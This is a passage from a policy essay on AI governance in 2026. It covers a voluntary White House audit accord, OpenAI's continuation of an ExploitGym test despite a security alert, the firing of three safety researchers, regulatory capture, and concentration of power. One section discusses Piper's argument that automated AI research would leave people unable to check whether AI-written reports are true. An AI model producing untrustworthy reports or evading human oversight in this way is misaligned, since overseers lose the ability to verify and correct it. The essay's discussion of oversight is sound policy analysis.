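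The White House added deadlines on December 3, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors a month before the standards are ready.

A voluntary accord can still be useful. Once every large company has an auditor, Congress can more easily require audits, and a company that refuses one will stand out. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. For now, a company that breaks its promise risks its reputation and the government's goodwill. The company also chooses the auditor who would report the failure.

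### Who is responsible inside the company

Rules and audits depend on particular people to carry them out. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue despite a security alert. A better rule would have made stopping the test the job of a named person who didn't also have to keep the research on schedule. Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies have appointed such people.

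Staff also need to feel able to raise problems. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

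Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company has good reasons to protect some information, especially about security weaknesses. But the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that could happen even if OpenAI followed its rules. Embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversations with staff, and they will learn less if employees aren't sure which conversations could get them fired. Companies that invite evaluators should therefore state clearly what staff may tell them.

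### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Terry writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic.

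*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers several pieces of evidence against the charge. AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect, and independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

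This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but a sincere proposal can still help the company that makes it. Outside testing and embedded evaluators would be a bigger burden for a new company than for Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as New York does with its revenue threshold, and by funding the testing with a fee that rises with company size. They should also be wary of letting the leading companies write the tests.

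### Whether less oversight is the plan

The journalist Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, thinks the companies' own goals are the main problem. Piper argues that even after the attack on Hugging Face, they intend to hand over as much research as possible to AI rather than plan for more human oversight. In Piper's view, this will leave people reading reports that AI systems wrote about experiments that AI systems ran. OpenAI has announced that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

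The companies' statements support Piper on automation, but they don't show that the companies want to lose control. A person could direct a largely automated laboratory if its reports were reliable and the important decisions came slowly enough. None of the pacing proposals, however, would make companies give up the goal of automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give people more time to read each report, but it wouldn't give them a way to know whether the report was true.

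Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if even the most careful company's safety work is badly inadequate, a race to the top that persuades other companies to match it won't be enough. He also supports keeping state laws and liability alongside any federal rules.

### Concentration of power

Slowing down could also give a small group too much power. If a law allowed only a few approved companies to train advanced models, those companies would face less competition. OpenAI's proposal lists competition as one protection against concentrated power. Buterin worries about a small group in one country controlling a technology that everyone else needs. His objection applies most strongly to the plan in which a few trusted companies get far ahead.

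A government might use an agency with the power to block training to punish a company it disliked or to reserve the best models for itself. Amodei therefore wants a defined administrative process instead of arbitrary or secret decisions. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would help, though an appeal could take longer than the 90 days at stake.

Racing also carries this danger. If automated research let one company pull far ahead, its executives could control systems that no rival or government could match. That would be less likely if every leading company slowed down, but if only the more careful ones did, a company that refused could take the lead.
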